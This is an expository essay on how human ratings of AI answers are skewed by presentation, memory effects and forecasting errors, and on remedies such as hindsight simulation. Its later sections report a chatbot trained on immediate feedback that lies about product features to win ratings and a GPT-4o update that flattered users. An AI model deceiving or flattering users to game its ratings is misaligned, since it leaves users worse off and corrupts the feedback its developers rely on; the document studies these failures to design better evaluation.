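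The list of questions can still mislead raters. In an experiment cited by Schkade and Kahneman, people estimating why a car failed to start gave more weight to causes listed by name than to the same causes grouped under "other". Similarly, a form with three questions about presentation and one about accuracy could make presentation seem more important. A rater who likes an answer overall may also give it high marks on every question. The developer then has to choose how to combine the marks, and a simple average of the four would make accuracy count for only a quarter of the total. A sensible compromise is to ask a few questions that follow from the chosen standard, keep one overall question, and investigate cases where the overall answer conflicts with the others.

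### When to use scores and when to use pairs

Scores work better when raters can judge an answer against a clear requirement. An answer to the tax question either gives the right total or does not, and showing two answers side by side mainly gives raters a chance to be distracted. Pairs are more useful when a quality is hard to judge from one answer, such as the completeness of backup advice or the rhythm of a poem. In both formats, raters should be able to record that two answers are equally good.

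A developer can compare the two formats by having different raters judge the same random sample of answers in each. When raters prefer different answers from a pair depending on the format, the developer can test both answers in actual use. The better format for that kind of task is the one in which raters more often prefer the answer that works. Agreement between the formats is only partly reassuring, since raters could favour the same attractive layout in both.

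### Instructions and training

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether developers can change how people judge. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin, and earned 50 points for reaching its destination. Participants could prefer the clip with more points or the one with better decisions. These can be different clips, because a vehicle may pick up several coins while driving away from its destination.

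Displaying the relevant number beside each clip moved people's choices toward it, in groups of about 40. But a developer who could calculate how good each answer was would not need raters, so training them is more realistic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught groups of ten people to calculate one of the two quantities, gave them practice with feedback, and then had them judge 50 pairs. Both groups shifted in the intended direction. Other groups had the same training but then judged a new game. Those trained to count points still did so, but those trained to assess decisions were no closer to that standard than an untrained group. The researchers suspect fatigue, because assessing decisions took a harder calculation. The untrained group also judged largely by the quality of decisions, which left less room for training to change people's judgments.

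Changing only the question had smaller effects. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices toward counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no statistically significant difference. In a version of the game with an element of chance, another wording, meant to draw attention to the expected outcome, also unintentionally moved people significantly toward judging the quality of decisions. The groups were tiny, and the statistical tests compared individual choices, many made by the same person, so the results may look more certain than they are.

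The experiments used game clips with a known scoring system, so they do not show that a better question will make people less susceptible to an attractive table. They do support testing a question before relying on it. For the backup answers, a developer could compare "Which answer do you prefer?" with "Which answer makes it more likely that the user will recover their photos?" The second question states the goal, but the rater still has to imagine whether the backup will work. Asking after the event is a separate option. More concrete training could show raters several polished answers that failed and explain what went wrong. This might make raters too suspicious of polish, so the examples should also include polished answers that worked.

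Raters' beliefs about the system can also affect their ratings. In the driving study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, people who had first watched a simulated car crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had watched the car drive well. The difference was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Showing raters only the system's best work or only its failures steers their ratings. The paper recommends showing them a representative sample of what the system does.

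### Making the answers look alike

The most direct way to stop a table from influencing a rater's choice is to remove it or give both answers one. Developers can display everything in the same font, strip out decorative formatting, or have a language model rewrite both answers in a common style. Tripathi and colleagues used rewriting to add distractions. Rewriting could also remove them, but someone would have to check that it kept the substance. Length is the hardest feature to equalise, because cutting a long answer may remove the sentence that made it useful. Adjusting the ratings statistically afterwards avoids rewriting, but it can't recover a detail the rater never noticed.

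Equalising presentation also removes any real help that the presentation gave users. Suppose that the table in answer B adds 0.2 to its usefulness, and that A is still better overall by 0.5. In plain text, A's lead grows to 0.7, and raters who judge the substance correctly would choose it 67% of the time. The correct figure for the answers as users would see them is 62%. This error is much smaller than the one in the original example, where biased raters who saw the table chose A only 43% of the time. But if the table added 1 to usefulness, A's lead would rise to 1.5 and its share to 82%, an error slightly larger than the bias that plain text was meant to correct. A developer can measure how much presentation changes people's choices by showing some raters the plain versions and others the originals. To measure how much of that change reflects a real benefit to users, the developer has to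 give both versions to people who will follow the instructions, and count the photos they recover.

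## Rating long conversations and long pieces of work

A rater can reread two short answers before choosing between them, but is more likely to rate a long session from memory. Besides duration neglect, psychologists have found that ratings from memory follow the peak-end rule, under which people remember an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. If both patterns hold for AI, a poor session could earn a high rating because it had one impressive answer and a good ending.

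### Film clips and cold water

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students a series of short, plotless films. The twelve test films were either pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, or unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a long version and a version about a third as long, and each student saw only one version of each film. Students moved a slider while watching to show how they felt, then marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort the film had given them overall.

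Tripling the length of the pleasant films made no reliable difference to the overall ratings, which averaged 49.7 out of 100 for short versions and 52.9 for long ones. Discomfort from the unpleasant films rose from 55.2 to 65.3, but the students' slider ratings showed that they felt worse as these films went on. Once the researchers accounted for each student's most extreme and final feelings, length barely correlated with the overall ratings. The sum of those two feelings correlated with the overall ratings at 0.78 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. The students gave length little weight even though they could tell which films were longer.

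In Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which still hurt but usually less. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. The students reported their discomfort throughout both trials. When the researchers repeated the experiment without those reports, 24 of 37 participants chose the longer trial.

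Kahneman and colleagues call this a mistake, because the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more. No student mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that anyone offered a towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell clearly during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 split almost evenly between the two trials.

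People also do this when they judge someone else's experience, which is closer to what a paid rater does when reading a transcript. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment in which people saw discomfort scores that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the first series only added five more minutes of discomfort.

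### Why the plain average matters

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 results from this line of research. The peak and end of an experience correlated at 0.58 with people's later evaluation of it, accounting for about a third of the variation. Duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted the evaluation about as well as the peak and end did.

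That comparison weakens the claim that people judge badly. Someone who remembered every moment and averaged them accurately would still give ratings that correlated with the peak and end, because both are part of the average. If the quality of six turns in a conversation varied independently along a bell curve, the average of the best and last turns would correlate with the average of all six at about 0.62. In real conversations a capable model tends to do well throughout, which would raise the correlation. A correlation of 0.58 could therefore arise if people used only the peak and end, or if they used every moment and made some random errors.

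The original experiments do not separate these explanations. Fredrickson and Kahneman calculated each student's average feeling during a film and found that it added no information, because they had chosen films that stayed much the same throughout. Averaging would also explain the cold-water choices, because the longer trial's milder half-minute lowers its average discomfort.

The finding about length still holds. If the quality of an experience is constant, its average is the same however long it lasts, so people who judge by the average will neglect duration. This is an error if they are asked how much pain or pleasure there was in total, which is roughly what the film experiment asked, but it is reasonable if they are asked "How good were the chatbot's replies?" A developer who wants to know whether the session was worth the user's time has to ask a different question.

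### Mixed experiences, ordinary days and long delays

Most chatbot conversations are more varied than the penguin film and less intense than the cold water used in other studies of how people rate experiences. In *From Experience to Memory* (2019), Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues had 40 students watch a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes that began cheerfully and ended in a murder. The students retold the story, rated how they had felt overall and then rated how they had felt during each part. Straight after the film, the most positive moment explained 42% of the variation in overall feeling and the average across the parts explained 29%. About a week later, the average explained 46% and the most positive moment 24%. The feeling at the end did not significantly predict the overall rating at either time. These percentages are imprecise because the study had only 40 people, and the students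 rated the parts from memory too.

Studies of ordinary life have found similar results. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in three countries, which found that people's average feeling over a day best predicted how they later judged it. They largely ignored how the day ended. Average feeling was also the best predictor for holidays of 2 to 16 days. Another study found that the influence of peaks and ends faded between three and seven weeks after the event. People take duration into account somewhat more when something draws their attention to it.

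A conversation may also lack a clear end. Fredrickson and Kahneman report an experiment in which strangers talked for several hours. Feelings during the last conversation closely matched views of the whole relationship among people who thought they would not meet again, but not among those who expected to continue another day. A user who closes a chat intending to return tomorrow may therefore give its last turn no special weight.

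The best recent evidence for the rule in software comes from a vocabulary app. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, found that among 32 students, overall feeling about a lesson correlated at 0.76 with the average of its peak and end, but at only 0.31 with the average of all its pages. In a second study, with 56 students, the researchers added warm colours and cartoon figures to the page announcing that the lesson was complete, to the final check-in page, or to both. Each change raised students' later ratings, although the vocabulary was the same. This is close to salience bias, since decorating one or two pages raised ratings of the whole lesson. But students who saw both decorated pages also remembered more words than those who saw neither, so some of the higher rating may have been deserved. The lessons lasted only a few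 minutes.

### Two conversations

Suppose each turn of a conversation has a known worth to the user, from 0 to 10. Conversation 1 has six turns worth 5 each. Conversation 2 has turns worth 2, 2, 9, 2, 2 and 7.

| | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 30 | 24 |
| Plain average | 5 | 4 |
| Average of peak and end | 5 | 8 |

Conversation 1 is more useful, and a rater who averages all the turns will rate it higher. A rater who relies only on the best and last turns will strongly prefer conversation 2. Real raters may do some of both. If the best and last turns make up half of the rating and the average of all turns makes up the other half, conversation 2 still scores higher, by 6 to 5. It scores higher whenever the best and last turns make up more than a quarter of the rating.

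The example assumes that the values of the turns add up, which is often false. If the user wants to recover one lost folder of photos, and the third turn of conversation 2 recovers it, the other five turns hardly matter. A rater would then be right to give the peak extra weight. A rater would also be right to give extra weight to the end of a session if it finally produces a working backup.

A total can also mislead, because turns take time. If conversation 1 had three more turns worth 1 each, perhaps polite checks on whether the user needs anything else, its total would rise from 30 to 33. But if each turn takes up 2 worth of the user's time and effort, the net value would fall from 18 to 15. A developer who rewarded the total would encourage chatbots to prolong conversations. One who rewarded the plain average would penalise these extra turns, but would see no difference between six turns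 worth 5 each and twelve turns worth 5 each that ended with the same backup. Time therefore has to be counted separately, and raters who neglect duration can't be relied on to account for it.

### What studies of chatbots and search have found

Older research on dialogue systems offers some evidence that a strong ending raises the overall rating. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) asked crowd workers to rate 40 written dialogues in which one person recommended films to another. A recommendation that the film-seeker accepted in the final turn affected the overall rating more than earlier turns did, and about 11% of the workers' comments mentioned late success. Workers also gave satisfactory ratings to 64% of the dialogues they considered inefficient, meaning that no suitable film came up within the first three exchanges.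 This looks like an end effect combined with duration neglect, but it is sensible for raters to care most about whether the film-seeker found a film, since that was the purpose of the dialogue. The evidence is thin, since Siro and colleagues selected only three turns per dialogue for separate rating.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had workers chat with early versions of Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot and rate each reply as well as the finished conversation. Ratings of later replies predicted the final score better than ratings of earlier ones. The researchers suggest a recency bias, in which people remember the latest turns best. Later ratings might also predict better because the conversations began with greetings, which reveal little about quality, and because a person rating the sixth reply already knows whether the chatbot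 has been repeating itself.

In search, early turns appeared to matter more. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) collected 1,131 conversations for *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*. In these conversations, people asked for information and human helpers, acting as the search system, looked it up. Giving early turns extra weight slightly improved predictions of users' satisfaction with the whole conversation. Given one satisfying and one unsatisfying conversation from the same user, a weighted average of the user's own turn ratings identified the satisfying one 87.8% of the time, compared with 86.6% for a plain average. These users had gone back through every turn just before giving their overall rating, which may have refreshed their memory of the beginning.

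All of these dialogues predate today's chatbots, and more recent work has not settled the matter. In Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), *SENSE-7*, 109 office workers rated the empathy of a language model's replies over 695 conversations. Overall ratings were substantially lower when even one reply had been poor. Raters may have given the worst reply extra weight, but a poor reply would also lower a simple average. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, measured people's mood after short chats on assigned topics such as gratitude or depression. The emotional tone of a person's first message predicted their mood best, followed by that of the last message and then the middle ones. People wrote the first message before the chatbot had replied, so its link to mood probably reflects the topic. A person can also leave a chat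 in a good mood without finding the chatbot useful.

A direct test of an end effect would keep the turns the same and change only their order, which none of these studies did. It is still unknown whether users of current chatbots overrate a session that ends well.

### Agents and their closing summaries

An AI agent may work alone for hours, perhaps sorting and copying 40,000 photos, and then summarize the result in a few paragraphs. If the user reads only that summary, the rating depends entirely on this last step. The peak-end rule is a poor guide here because it describes how people remember an experience, and the user never saw the work. The problem is closer to that of a rater who sees one attractive answer and does not notice what it leaves out.

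None of the studies above tests ratings of this kind, but an experiment would be simple to design. Researchers could attach two accurate summaries, one plain and one polished, to the same finished backup and ask different people to rate the work. They could also attach the same summary to a complete backup and to one with 500 photos missing. If the summary changed the ratings more than the missing photos did, the developer would know that people were mainly rating the summary.

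Until someone runs such a test, a cautious developer can have raters inspect the result before they read the summary. For the photos, raters would count the files in the copy and open a few dozen at random. They can then score the summary separately for clarity and accuracy, because a good summary is also useful to the user.

### Rating by turn, by segment or as a whole

Rating every turn shows a developer where a conversation went wrong. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* because a few turns may determine the user's experience, and a score for the whole conversation cannot identify them. Outsiders may also find single turns a little easier to judge. In the search conversations that Chu and colleagues collected, outside raters matched the user's own score on a five-point scale for 39% of turns and 33%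 of whole conversations. Both figures are low, and the larger disagreements often came from different views of how long a reply should be.

Rating each turn interrupts the user, costs more, and misses faults that appear only across turns. For example, a chatbot may recommend a storage service in the second turn and warn against it in the ninth. Each reply sounds sensible by itself, but a rater who judges the whole conversation can notice the contradiction.

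Smith and colleagues compared the methods and found that none was best overall. One test compared a chatbot trained on conversations with a version without that training, whose replies often made little sense in context. When workers chose between the two chatbots' replies at every turn, the trained one won the majority of turns in 93% of conversations. When workers compared two complete transcripts, it won 70% of the time. In another test, the chatbots differed only in that one had a minimum reply length. Workers comparing whole transcripts preferred the chatbot with longer replies 77% of the time, while separate scores for each conversation implied a win rate of only 58%.

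The researchers treat a larger margin as a sign of a more sensitive method. That makes sense for the untrained chatbot, which was worse, but less sense for length, because a method could produce a large margin by exaggerating a surface feature. The result may be another case of the side-by-side effect described in the previous section. A developer choosing a method should therefore test it on conversations of known quality, including pairs in which the longer or livelier conversation is worse.

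For very long sessions, raters can judge a sample of segments. These should be chosen at random, either from the whole session or from each of the beginning, middle and end, because anyone who picks segments by hand is likely to pick the memorable ones. If the turn scores in a 60-turn session typically vary by 2 points around their average, the average of six random turns will usually be within about 0.8 points of the true one. That is too rough for judging one session, but over 100 sessions the sampling error shrinks to about 0.08, which is enough to compare two models. Sampling is likely to miss rare, serious errors. If the AI tells the user to delete the original photos in one of the 60 turns, a sample of six has only a 10% chance of including that turn. Searching every turn for a short list of serious errors would address this.

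Developers can also estimate users' satisfaction with each turn without asking them. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) used a language model to score replies in programming chats from 1 to 5, and reviewers looked for thanks or complaints in the user's next message. Such estimates need checking against users' own ratings. The best automated evaluator that Wang and colleagues tested used each person's past ratings, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with users' own turn scores. General-purpose LLM judges reached about 0.2 at most.

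### Combining the scores

Asking people to rate each moment does not by itself correct their final judgment. The students in the first cold-water experiment reported their discomfort throughout, and most still chose the longer trial. A developer who distrusts raters' memory would do better to calculate the overall score from the turn ratings than to ask the same raters for one.

The way turn scores are combined should depend on the task. For a chat made up of separate questions, a plain average is a good start, with the time taken recorded alongside it. For a task with one goal, such as a working backup, the outcome should count first, and turn scores can help explain it. A dangerous error, such as one that loses the user's photos, may need to override the other scores because good replies elsewhere don't make up for it.

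One way to set the weights is to find the combination of turn scores that best predicts users' overall ratings. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) took this approach to conversations with Amazon's Alexa, using details of the last turn and averages over all turns. The method is useful for predicting users' ratings, but if users overvalue strong endings, the fitted weights on those endings will be too high. Weights meant to capture usefulness have to come from a measure of usefulness, such as the number of photos recovered.

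Developers who do ask for an overall rating can make it depend less on memory. Fredrickson and Kahneman suggest that drawing attention to time might overcome duration neglect, and that concrete reminders of each part would give richer evaluations than a general "How was it?" A rating page could show the transcript with elapsed times and ask the user to look through it before answering. Developers could also tell raters at the start what they will have to judge. In a second film experiment, students who knew in advance that they would rank the films gave more weight to the length of the unpleasant ones than students who did not, but the difference could have been due to chance.

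### Looking for a peak-end pattern

A developer who has both turn ratings and overall ratings can check for the pattern with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several quantities contributes to a result. The equation is

overall rating = a + w₁ × average + w₂ × peak + w₃ × end + w₄ × number of turns

where a is a constant and each w is a weight estimated from the data. If raters simply average the turns, w₂ and w₃ will be close to zero. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for the average, peak and end, with a and w₄ at zero, would give the two example conversations their ratings of 5 and 6. A w₄ near zero would suggest duration neglect, provided that the conversations differed enough in length. The same approach works for the worst turn.

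The estimates will be unreliable if the conversations are all alike. In the unpleasant films, peak and end feelings correlated at 0.91, so their effects were hard to separate. The data should include conversations with strong middles and weak endings, and the reverse. One group of people should rate the turns and another the whole conversation, because someone who likes a chatbot may rate everything higher. Li and colleagues had this problem at a Chinese clinic, where 324 patients rated the consultation, its high point and its end on the same form. The three ratings correlated with trust in the doctor at 0.84, 0.83 and 0.86, which are too close to show that the ending mattered most.

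Even a clear weight on the last turn may be justified. Users often stop because the problem is solved or because they have given up, so the last turn carries information about the outcome. Adding the outcome to the equation helps test this. If w₃ stays large among conversations that all produced a working backup in the same time, raters are giving the ending credit for something other than the outcome.

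An experiment can avoid most of these problems. A researcher takes six unrelated questions about storing photos, with a fixed answer to each, and arranges them in two orders, one with the best answer third and one with it last. Both versions then have the same length and the same total, average and peak quality. Different raters read each version and score the whole conversation. If the version that ends with the best answer scores higher, the position of that answer is the reason, and the gap in scores is an estimate of the end effect for that kind of conversation.

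## Choosing when to ask: before or after the consequences are known

When a user rates an AI's help with a backup as soon as the session ends, the rating is partly a forecast of facts, such as whether the copy will open, and of feelings, such as how much losing a photo will hurt. A developer can avoid the forecast by waiting to ask until the laptop fails, but that may take years, and many users will not reply by then. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how badly people forecast, which psychologists disagree about.

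### Predicting how an event will feel

People usually know whether an event will please or upset them. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reports that they are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. They sometimes underestimate their future feelings, as when shoppers who have just eaten don't foresee how much they will want ice cream later in the week. More often they overestimate them, an error called the impact bias.

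In one experiment, college students who were about to be randomly assigned to dormitories predicted how happy they would be a year later in a desirable or an undesirable one. They expected the dormitory to make a large difference, but a year later, students in desirable and undesirable dormitories were almost equally happy.

Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting* (2022) adds that the students expected the buildings' physical features to affect their happiness more than social life would, even though they said social life mattered more when asked directly. This is not clear evidence of salience bias. The buildings differed a lot and the social life did not, so it was reasonable to base a predicted difference in happiness on the buildings. The students' mistake was to expect such a large difference.

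Wilson and Gilbert attribute the impact bias partly to focalism, the tendency to overestimate how much one will think about an event and to underestimate the effect of everything else going on. Focalism is close to the focusing illusion, applied to one's own future. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues tested it in *Focalism* (2000) on 88 students who cared about a coming football game between their two universities. About half first estimated how many hours they would spend on classes, meals, studying and other activities on a day shortly after the game. These students predicted that a win or a loss would affect their happiness less over the following three days than the other students did, and they expected to think about the game less. The exercise made no significant difference to their predictions for the day of the game.

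That experiment measured only predictions, so it could not show that the more moderate ones were more accurate. Across the paper's football experiments, the exercise reduced fans' overestimates but did not eliminate them. A developer could similarly ask raters to describe the week in which a user would need the backup. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI answers, and it might simply make raters care less about a lost photo library.

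### A dispute about the question

In most of these experiments, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some days later. After the event, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people misread the first question. Someone who has just imagined an election result may think the researcher wants to know how they will feel about the result. Their prediction and their later answer would then differ even if both were accurate.

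Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked students how happy they would feel if Barack Obama won. When asked afterwards about their happiness in general, supporters of both candidates reported weaker reactions than they had predicted. When asked how they felt about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted. Predictions correlated at 0.89 with feelings about the victory and at 0.30 with general happiness. The 0.89 correlation overstates how well people predicted their own feelings, because it combines the two camps, and anyone could foresee that Obama's supporters would be happier about his victory than McCain's.

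In a separate survey, between 75% and 81% of students who had answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the election. Levine and colleagues then tried to clear up the misunderstanding in an experiment on exam grades. Most students received a lower grade than they expected. Those who had answered the usual question had predicted that their happiness after such a grade would be 4.42 out of 9, but they later reported 6.36. Other students had first answered questions about how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. They predicted 5.40 and later reported 6.03, so their error was two-thirds smaller, at 0.63 points compared with 1.94.

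When asked specifically about a disappointing grade, students predicted on average that their feelings would rate 4.34 and later reported 4.04, a difference that could be due to chance. But across all grades, the correlation between individual students' predictions and their later feelings was only 0.31. Many students mispredicted their own feelings even though the group's average was accurate. These individual errors matter less to a developer who pools thousands of ratings than to one who wants to personalize answers.

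Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. The average overestimate was 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked about general feelings after a delay. It was 0.37 when they asked about the event itself after a delay, and close to zero when they asked about the event immediately.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013) rejected this analysis in *The impact bias is alive and well*, arguing that it omitted many contrary studies, classified studies badly, mixed conditions designed to produce opposite effects and miscoded some results. They also argued that the new experiments had other explanations, including focalism. For example, people who expect an event to affect them strongly may be the ones who read the question as being about that event.

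In their reply, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) reported how the estimates of the bias changed under their critics' choices. Leaving out conditions meant to weaken the bias raised the estimate for delayed questions about the event from 0.37 to 0.53. Recoding the disputed studies raised the estimate for immediate ones from about zero to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most controversial studies. The bias was still larger for delayed questions about general feelings. Levine and colleagues also found that students who considered the election more important were no more likely to misread the question, which counts against the focalism explanation.

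The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much events will affect their general happiness, that focalism contributes to this, and that clearer questions reduce the error without removing it. They also accept that people sometimes mispredict their feelings about a particular event. Wilson and Gilbert accept that people are good at telling pleasant events from unpleasant ones, and that the impact bias covers errors about both strength and duration, but they dispute Levine and colleagues' central claim that people predict the strength of their feelings about a particular event well. Only about fourteen of the pooled studies asked about the event itself, so the size of the bias in that case remains uncertain.

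The most useful result for someone designing a rating may come from a small experiment in the 2013 reply, in which a short interruption before the rating made more difference than whether people were predicting a feeling or having it. People who read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole story, and their predictions averaged 4.92 out of 9. Other people read the whole story. Those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, those who first answered two questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

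A developer who compares immediate and hindsight ratings should use the same wording both times, name the answer being rated, and keep the time between the event and each question the same for every user. Otherwise, some of the difference between the ratings will come from the procedure. For example, "How satisfied are you these days?" is a poor follow-up to a question about backup instructions, because the user may not be thinking about backups.

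### Rating after a simulated outcome

Raters can also get facts wrong, and an AI system can mislead them into doing so. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *RLHS* and proposed a remedy called hindsight simulation. Before giving a rating, the person (or a language model standing in for one) sees a simulation of what happens after the user acts on the AI's advice.

Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as the sum of the rewards that follow from the user's decisions, with later rewards counting for less:

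U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number below 1. They then distinguish two ways of estimating it. The foresight value is the utility expected by someone who holds the beliefs that the user has after the conversation. The hindsight value is the utility expected under a model of the world that is kept separate from what the AI told the user.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and that the right set is worth 1 and the wrong one -1. A chatbot falsely says that a set has 8K, and the shopper is 95% sure it is telling the truth. The foresight value of buying the set is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (-1) = 0.90, but its hindsight value is -1. The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making the shopper more confident, but the hindsight value stays at -1 unless the chatbot changes what the shopper buys.

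This is also why Liang and colleagues think an imperfect simulation can help. Its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying. They also show that if the simulation covers N steps and rewards vary by at most 1 per step, later events can change the comparison between two AI systems by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 - γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, that is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The result assumes that raters see accurate outcomes. It is also less useful if the simulated period is short and the laptop fails after it ends.

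### The shopping experiment

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a customer on three products. It had access to each product's price and eight features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer had one essential requirement, such as 8K, and could buy one of the products or nothing.

Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 choices made by a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than by humans. The larger model played a customer who talked to the chatbots of two shops, made a purchase decision at each and said which shop's service was better. In one version, it judged the service straight after the conversations. In the other, it first learned whether the product it had bought met the customer's requirement.

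They measured success by "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores -1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. If two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, a customer who needs 8K scores 1 for buying the cheaper set and 0.77 for buying the other.

In simulation, a version of Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback had a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1, but its true utility was -0.71. The version trained with hindsight had a lower rating, 0.41, but its true utility was 0.18. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, it was less accurate, but true utility was still 0.12.

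Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants asked about features and prices, received answers the model had written in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

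| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' average immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, well within what chance would produce with about 100 people per group, yet one chatbot left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Among people who used that chatbot, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. A developer who collected more immediate ratings would have estimated the average rating more precisely but still learned little about usefulness.

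This is strong evidence that foresight can fail, but not that raters overvalue vivid answers. Participants rated the first chatbot well because it had misled them about facts they could not check, and a plain lie ("Yes, it has 8K") would have worked as well as a colourful one. To test for salience bias, researchers could give people two accurate answers, one plain and one striking, and compare their ratings before and after they learn how each purchase turned out. If the striking answer's advantage shrank even though both purchases turned out equally well, the first ratings had probably overvalued it.

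The result may also depend on the simulated judge. Liang and colleagues compared its choices with those of about 30 people in ten scenarios, and it matched the majority every time. With so few scenarios, though, a judge that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match all ten about 6% of the time. The human study is more reassuring, because participants preferred the hindsight-trained chatbot once they knew the outcome. But they were spending imaginary money, and the session took about five minutes.

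Hindsight also covers only what the rater sees. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 as the only suitable option, without mentioning another for $770. The customer's purchase met the requirement, so the hindsight information did not reveal the omission, and the true utility was still 0.81. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, where the judge receives the full information. Outside a simulated shop, however, people rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

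Outcomes are harder to simulate for the backup. A shop's database records whether a television has 8K, but a simulation of the backup depends on a guess about how often an untested copy is corrupt. If it shows a corrupt copy to one rater in a hundred when the true rate is one in ten, most raters will see answer B succeed and will think A's advice about testing is a waste of time. Showing every rater a failure would be the opposite mistake, because a vivid story about lost wedding photos could lead them to overvalue caution. A better approach is to give raters the range of outcomes, for example "the copy failed for 10 of 100 users", and describe plainly what a failure meant.

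Even then, raters who read about a failure have to imagine how it would feel. If Levine and colleagues are right, raters may predict the distress of discovering the loss fairly well but overestimate its effect on the user's life as a whole.

### Evidence from deployed chatbots

OpenAI had trouble with immediate feedback in April 2025. It updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The company explained the next month that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off.

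OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the update sometimes made the model say "what sounded nice instead of what was actually helpful". The company reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better ways to measure long-term usefulness, beyond users' first reactions. It did not explain how it measured long-term usefulness or publish any results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new measures would have caught the problem. The episode shows that a small weight on immediate approval can change a model used by hundreds of millions of people, although it is about sycophancy more than salience.

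A study that Anthropic published in January 2026 searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions at odds with their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. Approval fell below the usual level where users showed signs of having acted on such advice or value judgements, sometimes with regret. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them continued to approve.

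This pattern broadly agrees with the shopping experiment. It also suggests that hindsight ratings improve on immediate ones only if the user discovers what went wrong. Someone who never learns of a tax error will be just as pleased a year later. The evidence is limited because a language model classified the conversations, few users click the buttons, and people who seek validation may approve of more answers anyway.

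### Comparing the options

Developers can ask for a rating immediately, after the real consequences are known, or after showing a simulated outcome. They can also skip the question and record whether users come back. OpenAI said in the August post that it looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

| | Cost | Dropout | Memory | Linking the result to the answer |
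|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Low | Low | Fresh | The answer is clear, but its result is unknown |
| Delayed rating | High and slow | Often high | Can be faulty | Difficult, because luck and other advice matter |
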